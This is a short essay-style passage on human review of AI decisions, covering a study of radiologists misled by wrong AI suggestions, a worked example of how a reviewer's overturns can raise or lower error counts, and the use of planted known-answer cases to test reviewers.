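The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, they classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. These specialists can often learn from later biopsies whether they were right, but asylum officers and doctors who withdraw life support get little or no such feedback.

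Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the errors but also overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions, or 18, so the number of errors falls to 88. If she overturns 5% of the correct decisions, or 45, the number of errors rises from 100 to 115. She intervenes 48 times in the first case and 75 times in the second. If the right answers never became known, an overseer couldn't tell from those figures whether the reviewer was helping, and the reviewer couldn't learn from experience to do better.

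An overseer could plant cases with known answers among the real ones and check whether the reviewer notices the mistakes in them. This test would catch a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. It would be weaker evidence of her judgment on the real cases, since the planted ones may be easier or different in other ways.

A reviewer can still be useful without feedback if she has information the system lacks. She might call a claimant about a missing page, or find out from a patient's sister that he had changed his mind about ventilators. She needs enough time to do this and the authority to act on what she learns.

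She may also be there to take responsibility for a choice between values, such as whether a small chance of recovery justifies another month of intensive care. That is a good reason to have a person decide, but it doesn't make the system's predictions more accurate. The hospital still needs another way to find out whether a patient given a 5% chance of recovery should have been given 20%.
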